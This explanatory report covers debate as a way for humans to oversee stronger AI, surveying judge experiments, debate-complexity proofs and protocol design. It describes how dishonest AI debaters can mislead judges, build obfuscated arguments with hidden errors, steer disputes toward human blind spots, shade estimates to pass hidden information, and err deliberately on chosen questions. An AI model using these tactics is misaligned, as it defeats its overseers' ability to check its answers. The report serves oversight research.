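Hiding a story from the judge creates only an information gap. In 2024, researchers at NYU tried to create a capability gap instead. Their judges were five people who could not program, and each question consisted of a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs. The judges could see everything the debaters could see and could search the web, but they did not know how to read the code. The researchers wanted to find out whether debate could still lead them to the correct output.

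The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project. The first used easy programming problems, and GPT-4 Turbo could not argue well enough for wrong outputs. The second used harder problems and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help when the instructions hinted at lying. The researchers removed the hints and gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps to make its case more concrete. The dishonest side still made obvious mistakes, and the honest side often went wrong on these problems too.

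People judged consultancies too accurately, which was a sign that something was wrong with the experiment. If someone who cannot read code usually catches a lone AI adviser defending a false answer, the experiment does not represent an adviser that can fool its overseer. The researchers therefore did not count the pilots as evidence against debate. The models of 2023 and 2024 are out of date, so we can infer little about current systems from how badly those models lied. An organiser should still check that a single adviser can mislead the judges at all before comparing formats.

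### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test without a hidden text. The test covers ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, with ten narrower questions about each. One question is about American policy on supersonic travel in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, restricting an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights were not viable.

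Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The resulting 600-word debate takes about three minutes to read. The judges were recruited online, made no claims about their knowledge of science, and were told not to look anything up. Each judge took part in one debate or one consultancy, and chose between the two statements before and after it.

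Of the 92 people who read a debate, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) afterwards. Nineteen changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, an imbalance that is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 41 (51.3%) were right beforehand and 39 (48.8%) afterwards. They changed their minds more often than the debate judges, but about equally in both directions. Although their accuracy did not improve, their average confidence rose more, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 58 to 68 for the debate judges.

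#### Why the judges began below chance

These judges did worse than chance because many of them held a related false belief. Before the narrow question, the researchers asked a general one, such as whether anyone has built a working supersonic aircraft, and they balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges had answered it wrongly. They wrote each false narrow statement to fit the false general belief. Somebody who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will naturally prefer the account of a failed research programme.

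Only nine of the 45 debate judges with a false general belief chose the correct narrow statement (20%), compared with 29 of the 47 with a true one (62%). Across both groups, 38 of 92 chose correctly.

Judges started below chance, at 41%, so accuracy would have risen to 50% even if the debate had only persuaded everyone to drop their first answer and toss a coin. That would account for just over half of the 16-point improvement. The rest is the difference between the final accuracy of 57.6% and chance. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval for that final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. The experiment is good evidence that debate corrected mistaken answers, but on its own it does not establish that these judges ended up more accurate than chance.

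Carro and colleagues had other participants read debates alone before discussing them in groups, and the results from these first readings help narrow the estimate. After they read alone, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% among people who later talked to other people, and from 50% to 54% among those who later talked to AI models. Neither rise was statistically significant by itself. When all three sets of readers are pooled, about 320 people, accuracy after the debate was roughly 59%, with an interval of about 53% to 64%. That is probably above chance, but about four in ten verdicts were still wrong.

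The comparison with consultancy is also less decisive than it looks. The final scores were 53 out of 92 for debate and 39 out of 80 for consultancy, a difference chance could easily produce (p is about 0.25). The changes in score differ more clearly, with a rise of 16 points in the debate group and a fall of 2.5 in the consultancy group (p is about 0.03, before correcting for multiple tests). But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

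### What to compare debate with

An accuracy of 84% or 58% means little unless we know how the judges would have done otherwise. Khan and colleagues recommend a different comparison for each kind of gap between judge and debaters. Where the judge lacks information, they would compare debate with consultancy, because an unaided judge who cannot see the story can only guess. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began with a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Almost any relevant quotation would improve on that, so beating the unaided judge shows very little. Where the judge can see everything but reasons less well than the debaters, they would compare debate with the unaided judge, who may already do fairly well and could do worse after reading two clever arguments.

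Consultancy has a weakness of its own as a comparison, because the consultant defends the wrong answer in half of all cases. Michael and colleagues chose this deliberately as a worst case, and noted that a real assistant may be right more often. The difference matters to anyone deciding between formats. Their human consultants deceived judges in 40% of the cases where they defended the wrong answer, so judges were right in 60% of those cases. For overall accuracy to reach 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If a share q of an assistant's answers is correct, the judge's expected accuracy with that assistant is

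0.88q + 0.60(1 − q).

When q is about 0.86, this equals the 84% that judges achieved with debate. If the assistant is more reliable than that, one adviser would serve the judge better than two. The calculation is rough, since judges who knew that the assistant was usually right would trust it more, but it shows why a 50:50 experiment cannot settle the choice between one adviser and two for a system that is rarely wrong.

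An organiser can also accept the system's answer without any judge. If the system is right 90% of the time, this gives 90% accuracy, compared with the 84% and 88% that judges reached in the main tests of debate about hidden stories. An organiser who needs a one-off answer should therefore estimate how often the system is right before paying for a judge. This option is useless for training, however, because a system that always receives approval learns nothing from it. It is also risky if the system might choose which questions to get wrong, because its errors could then fall on the cases that matter most.

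The judge might also do better with the evidence and no arguments. Judges in the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues were most accurate this way, and Khan and colleagues found that model judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. In the dam example, the organiser would show the judge the annual report and the engineer's letter without either side's interpretation of them. Somebody still has to select the passages. Advocates for both answers did so in these experiments, but one adviser selecting alone could omit the letter.

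In double consultancy, the judge reads two consultants who argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. Comparing this with a single consultant and with a debate separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports this comparison with a model judge. On the harder questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two, and 65.7% with a debate. More than half of debate's gain over a single consultant therefore came from having an advocate for each answer. If people respond in the same way, an organiser could get much of the value of debate from two separate statements, which are easier to produce and shorter to read.

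Any two formats being compared should take the judge about the same time and effort. Michael and colleagues allowed equal text per round, and Khan and colleagues set the same limit on every transcript. Without such a rule, debate might do better only because it gives the judge more to read, or worse only because the judge runs out of time. It also helps to record how long judges spend, since they may read one format faster than the other.

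### From hidden evidence to harder reasoning

The two clearest results in favour of debate, 84% against 74% and 88% against 78%, come from questions about stories hidden from the judge, where the honest debater can quote the sentence that answers the question. Michael and colleagues found that human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so a few well-chosen sentences were usually enough.

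A capability gap may be harder to close. Suppose two AIs disagree about whether the dam's spillway could cope with an extreme flood. Both cite the same engineering report, which the judge has in full. One says that the calculation treats two sources of floodwater as independent, and the other replies that the correction on the next page deals with this. More quotations won't help a judge who can't tell whether the correction is adequate. The honest debater has a few hundred words to teach the judge enough hydrology to understand the point, while the other debater tries to keep the judge confused.

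Khan and colleagues accept that their results depend on evidence that the judge can verify. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. They also point out that future models may know things from training that they cannot cite. Michael and colleagues add that their judges came to each question with no opinion, which is rarely the case when questions aren't about fiction.

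The experiment by Carro and colleagues is closer to the real problem, because the debaters knew more than the judges and had no private text to quote from. But the questions were hard only because few people know the facts, and answering them did not require a long chain of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. They also required each debater to argue in line with the general belief behind its statement, so the dishonest debater on supersonic travel had to claim that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed. A judge who remembers Concorde can reject that without following the argument, and a freer opponent would surely have picked a position that was harder to refute.

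The drop from 88% with hidden stories to under 60% with unfamiliar science cannot be attributed to the lack of quotations alone, because the judges, models, questions and rewards also changed, and the science judges began with false beliefs. Still, an organiser whose questions depend on difficult reasoning should not expect 88%. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with model judges, when there was no information gap, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered directly.

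### Opposing experts in court

Common-law courts have long relied on opposing advocates to bring out the evidence, and Michael and colleagues review legal scholars' criticisms of this practice. A more skilled advocate may win despite having a weaker case. In American criminal trials, the prosecution usually has more money and easier access to forensic laboratories, and either side may withhold evidence to surprise the other. Some of these problems disappear when the same AI model argues both sides, since neither side has more skill or a larger budget, but the judge still has difficulty weighing two opposing accounts.

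Psychologists have tested part of that difficulty with mock jurors. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, gave jurors a written transcript of a trial in which an expert testified for the defence. They varied the quality of the research behind this testimony and whether the prosecution called an expert to answer it. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, and more of them voted to convict. But jurors who heard the reply did not discount flawed research more heavily than sound research, even when the opposing expert directly addressed the first expert's methods.

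General distrust of this kind can look like better judgement if an organiser counts only the wrong answers that judges reject. Suppose judges accept a correct adviser's answer in 90% of cases and a wrong adviser's answer in 40%. If the adviser is wrong half the time, the judges are right in 75% of cases. Suppose adding an opponent lowers the two acceptance rates to 70% and 20%. The judges now accept half as many wrong answers, but they reject three times as many correct ones and are still right in 75% of cases. To notice this, the organiser has to report accuracy separately for cases where the first adviser was right and cases where it was wrong.

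The human debates run by Michael and colleagues do well on that test. Adding an opponent raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 84% where a lone adviser would have been lying, and lowered it only from about 88% to 84% where the adviser would have been honest. Their judges could ask questions and trust the quotations, whereas the mock jurors had only the word of two experts. That may explain the difference, although nobody has varied these features within one experiment to find out. This possibility gives an organiser a reason to worry most about distrust when the debaters have no evidence the judge can verify.

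### Choosing a format

The table lists the experiments with human judges. Percentages are not comparable across rows because the questions and judges differed.

| Study | Judges and task | Comparison | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers; story visible for 90 seconds | Marked passages, with or without arguments | No clear benefit from arguments |
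| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers; story visible for up to five minutes | Marked passages, with or without arguments | 72.2% with arguments, 74.8% without |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 students and researchers; hidden story | Debate or consultancy | 84% debate, 74% consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Same group and task | Debate or consultancy | 78% debate, 80% consultancy |
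| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected judges; hidden story | Debate or consultancy | 88% debate, 78% consultancy |
| NYU code pilots | Five non-programmers; output of a piece of code | Debate or consultancy | Abandoned, as the models argued too poorly |
| Carro and colleagues | 172 online participants; unfamiliar science | Before and after a debate or consultancy | Debate 41.3% to 57.6%; consultancy 51.3% to 48.8% |

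The case for debate is strongest where a lone adviser could mislead the judge and an opponent could point to something the judge can check, as in a dispute over what a long contract or a set of company records contains. The case is weak where judges can examine the material themselves in the time available, as in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues. The organiser should then have judges spend their time on the evidence. The case is also weak where the system is already right more often than the judges, unless the organiser suspects that the system errs on purpose or needs the judges' verdicts for training. For questions that depend on reasoning the judge cannot follow, the evidence from human judges so far supports testing debate but not relying on it.

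A trial should use questions that resemble the real ones but have known answers, and should compare debate with a single adviser and with an unaided judge. It also needs to be larger than most of the trials in the table. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 74% and 84% accuracy, an organiser needs about 260 independent verdicts in each format, and more if the same few people judge all the cases.

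## Reducing a large question to a step the judge can check

A judge who cannot follow a flood calculation may be able to tell whether one line of it is correct. If the debaters can narrow their disagreement to that line, the judge only has to assess that line correctly, however long the calculation is. This is the strongest argument that a person with little time and no expertise can supervise a system that reasons far better than they do. Part of the argument is a mathematical theorem, but applying it to people is harder because people make mistakes, words are ambiguous, and sometimes neither debater can find the error.

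### Narrowing the dispute

Under a rule called recursion, the debaters pick one disputed claim, make it the subject of the next round, and repeat this until the claim is small enough for the judge to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a piece of software. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which uses a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge looks up which version is installed, without having to understand the whole change.

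The same rule works on a calculation of a million steps. The debater who makes the claim, usually called Alice, states the result she had reached halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and her opponent, Bob, picks that half. Alice then states the result halfway through that half, and so on. After 20 halvings, only one step is left.

Cross-examination reduces a large question to one checkable step in a single move. Alice writes out every step at the start, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

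### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge then has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (values of 0 or 1) that a judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whichever side is lying. They describe the question as a circuit, a network of simple components called gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs to inspect at most

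log₂(s) + 3

bits. For a million gates, log₂(s) is about 20, so the total is about 23.

The proof describes a debate that achieves this. Suppose Alice says that the circuit's output is 0 and Bob says that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate, a million bits in all.
2. Bob names one gate. He chooses a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or the final gate if Alice has written 1 there.
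3. The judge reads the number of that gate (20 bits), the value Alice gave it (one bit) and the values of its two inputs (two bits).
4. Bob wins if the gate's value is wrong for its inputs, or if he named the final gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the output really is 0, Alice can write the true value of every gate, and Bob has no error to point to. If the output is 1, Alice has to either write 1 at the final gate, which concedes the debate, or write a false 0 there. The final value would be true if every gate followed correctly from its inputs, so a false final value means that at least one gate is wrong, and Bob names it. The judge can ignore the other 999,999 gates because Bob would have named one of them if that would have won him the debate.

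No cleverer debate could greatly reduce the number of bits the judge must read. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on what they have already read, has only about a million places they might look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, a judge who reads fewer than 20 bits will never look at some of them, and will miss a change there. Letting the judge choose at random reduces the number of bits they must read by at most about three.

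The paper extends the result to essentially every problem that debate can settle in theory, by having Alice also carry out the judge's procedure while Bob looks for a mistake in it. It estimates that the judge must read around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That figure is near the minimum, and the upper bound depends on the size of the circuit. If a million-bit question needs a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates, the upper bound is 63 bits, which is still very few.

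Twenty of the 23 bits are only the address of a gate, which a person would read as a single number. To decide, the person compares three values, which is within the limits of working memory.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, that each step makes sense on its own, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgement, debaters with limited computing power, and tests with real language models among the open problems.

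Few steps in an ordinary argument make sense on their own, as a logic gate does with its two inputs and fixed rule. In the dam debate, a judge can check in isolation whether a record says that the tunnel repair ended in March 1964. But whether this means that the plant then reached full capacity depends on what else was broken at the time. If the organiser shows the judge only the disputed step, the judge may lack the information needed to assess it, but including all the context would leave the judge with a long transcript to read again.

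Experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in 2020 suggest that it is hard to reduce a large question to steps that judges can check reliably. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) recounts that each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. An organiser can look for the same problem by giving one step to several judges separately. If they disagree about what the step means, it is not yet small or self-contained enough.

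### When people disagree about a step

Some steps have no answer that everyone would agree on. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows for this by treating human judgement as a random oracle, a source that the debaters and judge can consult but not look inside. Each time it is asked a given question, it answers yes with the same probability.

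One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice works through the studies and must exclude any with clearly flawed methods. For one study, she estimates that three-quarters of people would say the methods are clearly flawed. If Bob disagrees with her estimate, he stops the debate there, and the organiser puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

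The number of ratings does not depend on the length of the review. It depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in the judgements. If K is 1, shifting the probability of a yes by up to one percentage point on every question shifts the probability of the conclusion by less than one point. The published protocol sets

d = ⌈150K⌉ and r = 192 d² log 100,

where r is the number of judgements needed on the one disputed step and the brackets mean rounding up. With K = 1, d is 150. Taking the logarithm as natural, r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million judgements. (The paper does not state the base where it gives the formula, and base 2 would make it 28.7 million.) At a minute each, 19.9 million judgements would occupy one person for about 166 working years. In return, the theorem promises only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time,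 although repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

These constants were chosen to be large enough for the proof to work and were not tuned for practical use. The paper also gives a version of the theorem, checked in Lean, with different constants, and recommends trusting those if in doubt. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the formula with the original constants.

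The protocol requires so many human judgements mostly because it demands high precision. The raters' average must be precise enough to show whether Alice's estimate is off by 1/(4d), which is one part in 600, or about 0.17 percentage points. An ordinary opinion poll with a margin of error that small, at 95% confidence, would need about 346,000 answers when opinion is evenly split. A margin of five points would need about 384 answers, and ten points about 96. If rough agreement is enough, an organiser can therefore settle a disputed step with a practical number of people, though it will still take dozens of judgements if people are divided over it.

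Fragile arguments require many more judgements, because r grows with the square of K. At K = 10, the formula gives about two billion judgements, and K can be as large as the number of steps.

Adding raters does not correct a systematic error, because the protocol treats the average human answer as the truth. The paper leaves open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some set of questions. A debater might steer the dispute towards those questions.

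Holland and colleagues show that the margin also lets Alice convey information the judge never asked about, by shading many estimates slightly without losing the debate. This information can build up with each round. Their result concerns what the transcript reveals, and they did not test whether it changes what people believe. Still, a correct verdict does not guarantee that the judge has learned only what was relevant.

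### When the judge gets the check wrong

A tired or hurried judge can get even a step with a definite answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues account for this in their calculation. Their setting is closer to consultancy than to debate. The person runs a series of checks on one AI system's claim, rejects it at the first failure, and accepts it once enough checks pass.

Let q be the largest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes. The chance that a false claim survives one check is then at most

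1 − c(1 − q).

Multiplying a false claim's chances of passing each check gives a bound on its chance of passing all of them. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but each one also gives the judge another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

The authors apply this to checking the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. In one design, the person multiplies the matrices in full. This would catch any error if done perfectly, but the authors assume the person manages that only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could get through in 6.2% of cases. The other design divides the same total effort among five short random checks. Each catches a wrong product only half the time, but the person carries it out correctly about 99.1% of the time. With all five checks, a wrong product gets through in at most 3.3% of cases, and a correct one passes in at least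 91.1%. If the organiser will tolerate 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, only the design with five short checks meets both limits.

These error rates are assumptions rather than measurements. With half the assumed mental load, the full multiplication also meets both targets. The paper's simulations used a language model as the checker, so they do not provide error rates for people. An organiser can estimate c by mixing steps with known answers into the judges' work. These steps should resemble the ones debaters dispute, since easy ones would make c look too high.

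Another of their examples shows how much an opponent contributes. An AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks requirements drawn at random from a complete list. Suppose the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements. Each draw has a 1% chance of finding it, so the organiser needs 299 draws to get the chance of missing it below 5%, even without making any mistakes. Checking all 100 would be quicker. If an opponent has found the conflict and points out that Dr Lee is due in two rooms at 10:15, the organiser needs only one check.

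### The OpenAI experiments of 2019

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tried in the second half of 2019 to make debate work with people in all the roles. The debaters argued about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The puzzles need little mathematics but confuse people who don't understand the physics. The team aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The write-up gives no accuracy figures, so the experiments are useful mainly for showing how debates went wrong.

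At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Online workers judged the transcripts, but they rushed. The team then used very able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate, six times the target. These free-form debates still did not work reliably.

Dishonest debaters could evade questions. In a debate about an iceberg, one debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question in return. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections each side had answered. Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by framing the problem early. They broke it down in a misleading way and then made individually true claims, so the honest debater had to attack their account instead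 of giving one.

The team responded with stricter rules:

- Both debaters present their arguments at the same time, each with two to four supporting claims and no more than 250 characters in total.
- Each then writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
- The debater whose argument is under attack either concedes an objection or challenges it.
- One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
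- The judge decides the whole debate on the final round, and assumes that one debater is completely honest. A debater caught in a clear lie therefore loses.

The arguments and objections in a final round total at most 1,000 characters, or about 170 words. A judge who reads 200 words a minute can read them in under a minute and spend the rest of the ten minutes on earlier rounds and on thinking.

#### Ambiguity and questions to a copy

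The short character limits also made it harder to expose a debater who switched between two meanings of a term. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and its air pocket together, or only the ice that remains. Displacement does not change under the first meaning, and although it increases under the second, that does not make the water spill over. The dishonest debater could switch meanings depending on which part of the argument was attacked. Explaining the switch in 250 characters to a judge new to the subject did not work reliably.

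The team's answer was another form of cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen what came later, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about prime numbers. The dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Recursion narrows this to a claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and then to a claim that there are two "between 5 and 10". The last claim is true only if the range includes 5, since 7 is the only other prime in it, but then the total for the numbers up to 10 counts 5 twice.

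The honest debater asks an earlier copy what "between" means, then attacks the count of two if the copy excludes 5, or the addition if it includes 5. If the copies give inconsistent answers, the honest debater shows those answers to the judge. The questioning takes up little of the judge's time because it happens outside the main debate and the judge sees only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

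Human debaters can't be copied, so for cross-examination Barnes and colleagues instead went back to the earlier point in the debate, committed the debater to an answer and replayed the debate from there. This requires good faith on both sides. They also designed a version with teams of two, in which one partner waits outside the room, but had not tried it. Cross-examination is easy to apply with AI debaters, because an organiser can run the same model again without the later messages. The team found cross-examination promising in several debates, but these were mostly internal trials by people still revising the rules.

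### An error that nobody can find

All these rules rely on the honest debater to find the flaw. Barnes and colleagues had already seen this fail in a debate where Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances must be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one jet would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where.

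Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) reported a general problem for which they had no fix. A dishonest debater could often produce an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The dishonest side then wins, because the rules count an argument as sound if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it.

Suppose, for example, that a very large number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that this is false for at least one range, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to guess which range to challenge, and after several rounds of narrowing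 has almost certainly chosen one that contains no factor. The judge then checks the claim about that small range, finds that it is true, and wrongly decides in favor of the dishonest debater.

This is consistent with the 23-bit theorem, which assumes that Bob can find any error. Letting Bob win by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere would not help, because a dishonest Bob could then defeat every long argument. An organiser may notice the problem when an opponent gives a separate reason to reject the conclusion but cannot say which step fails, although an opponent who is wrong can do the same.

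The doubly-efficient protocol avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. In the software example, she would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This loses the main advantage of recursion, which is that debaters can expand only the part they dispute.

### Making the claimant find the mistake

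Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until the last round, when a human judges the one that is left. Alice's reward is larger the further Bob's probability is from the truth, provided she has the direction right.

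Suppose Alice presents 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob is off by one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. If neither side can find the mistake, Bob now wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this, on average over many questions, with computing power comparable to Alice's, as long as each claim has only a few subclaims. Their bound on the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten.

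The same tactic would let a dishonest Bob attack a correct argument. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them, Bob can again assign each a 99% probability and say that the conclusion is probably false. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so an honest Alice gains little by correcting him. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing.

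For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most do. The conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion fails at most 20% of the time. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion every time.

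An unstable argument loses even when it is correct. This is the safer error for an organiser who wants to avoid accepting false claims, but it excludes some sound reasoning altogether. The authors suggest that debaters could send mathematical subclaims, which tend to be fragile, to a proof checker such as Lean and debate only the rest. The 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

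*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too fragile, and she loses at once, or draws a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice's claim is false, each draw has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

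The judge's workload is larger than one would expect from the figure of 23 bits. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. To be 95% sure of catching it, an organiser would need up to 191 runs, each ending in a human check. Checking everything, with 99 subclaims at each level, would take 970,299 checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

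The support for both protocols is mathematical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list features of prover-estimator debate for others to try with language models, but report no experiments of their own with models or people. An organiser would need to know how many real arguments are stable enough and how often a person judges the last remaining subclaim correctly, but neither has been measured yet.

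## Setting the length, the time and the number of cases per judge

Even after the debaters have narrowed a dispute, an organiser must decide how much they may write, how long the judge may spend and who ends the debate. The organiser must also decide how many debates to give one judge in a day, because someone who judges the first one well may be careless by the fortieth.

### Words and rounds

The main human studies set the following limits:

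| Study | Limit for each side | Rounds | Questions from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 500 characters, about 85 words | One | None |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The same, plus a rebuttal | Two | None |
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters a turn, about 130 words | Judge decides; average 2.7 | After every round |
| Khan and colleagues | 150 words a turn | Three | In one of two versions |
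| Carro and colleagues | 100 words a turn | Three | None |

Michael and colleagues settled on a limit of 750 characters per turn after trying others. Debaters did not always fill a longer turn, and in a shorter one they sometimes could not make a coherent argument. The researchers expect other kinds of questions to need different limits.

Khan and colleagues compared two argument lengths in a preliminary trial with 32 questions. Debaters wrote 80 to 110 words per argument in one version and 300 to 350 in the other. Over three rounds, the two debaters' arguments came to roughly 570 words in the short version and 1,950 in the long one, which adds about seven minutes of reading at 200 words a minute. Accuracy was between 86% and 92% in all their preliminary trials, so the longer arguments changed it by six points at most. Before this trial, nine of 16 judges surveyed had said that longer arguments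 were easier to judge. An organiser who followed their preference would give judges much more to read, with little evidence that their verdicts would improve.

Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because debaters need one to state their case, one to criticise the other side and one to reply. They tested up to six rounds, but only with model judges. Extra rounds did not make these judges more accurate, and the weakest model became significantly less accurate after the second round. Seven of the 16 people surveyed wanted more than three rounds, but the survey did not measure accuracy.

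### Questions and searches

The two teams reached different conclusions about letting the judge ask questions. In pilot debates without questions, Michael and colleagues found that nobody corrected judges' basic misunderstandings. The debaters decided together when to stop, and often stopped too early because the honest debater overestimated their own case. Khan and colleagues found that questions didn't improve accuracy, but their debates always ran for three rounds, so nobody could end one early. With a fixed number of rounds, an organiser can probably do without questions, unless judges in a trial misread the problem.

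Researchers usually forbid outside searches because a judge who finds the answer online no longer depends on the debate. In real use, that independence would be an advantage. But searching takes time away from reading, so the organiser should set aside separate time for it.

### Maximum and minimum times

Time limits have ranged from 90 seconds, in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, to none, in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 verdicts, which is at least nine minutes per verdict on average if the hours cover all the verdicts. Reading a 900-word transcript once takes four and a half minutes at 200 words a minute, so these judges spent about as long again rereading and thinking. Twice the time of a first reading is therefore a reasonable starting point for a time limit. A tight limit is riskier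 when verdicts are used to train the debaters, because models can learn to mislead evaluators who are short of time.

A minimum time per case might prevent some careless verdicts, but its benefit is hard to infer from how long successful reviewers take. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests did not catch. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent 10.8 minutes on a task when they succeeded and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Participants who found a defect also had to repair it, so part of the extra time was a result of finding it rather than a cause.

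Forcing people to slow down has also failed in a related task, searching images for rare objects. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried it, people did not find more of the objects, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A judge who has to wait for a "submit" button to unlock may not spend that time reading.

### Judges who stop too early

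Michael and colleagues examined every human debate that a judge got wrong and labelled the cause, or causes, of the mistake. In 25% of these debates, the judge decided after a single round, before either side had answered the other. In another 8%, the judge switched to the other answer and immediately ended the debate, so nobody could reply to the new reasoning.

There were only about 24 wrong verdicts, so these percentages represent about six and two debates. If one more round had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The true gain would probably be smaller, since some of these judges might have made the same mistake later. The labels cover only wrong verdicts, so we cannot use them to work out how often judges who stopped after one round were right.

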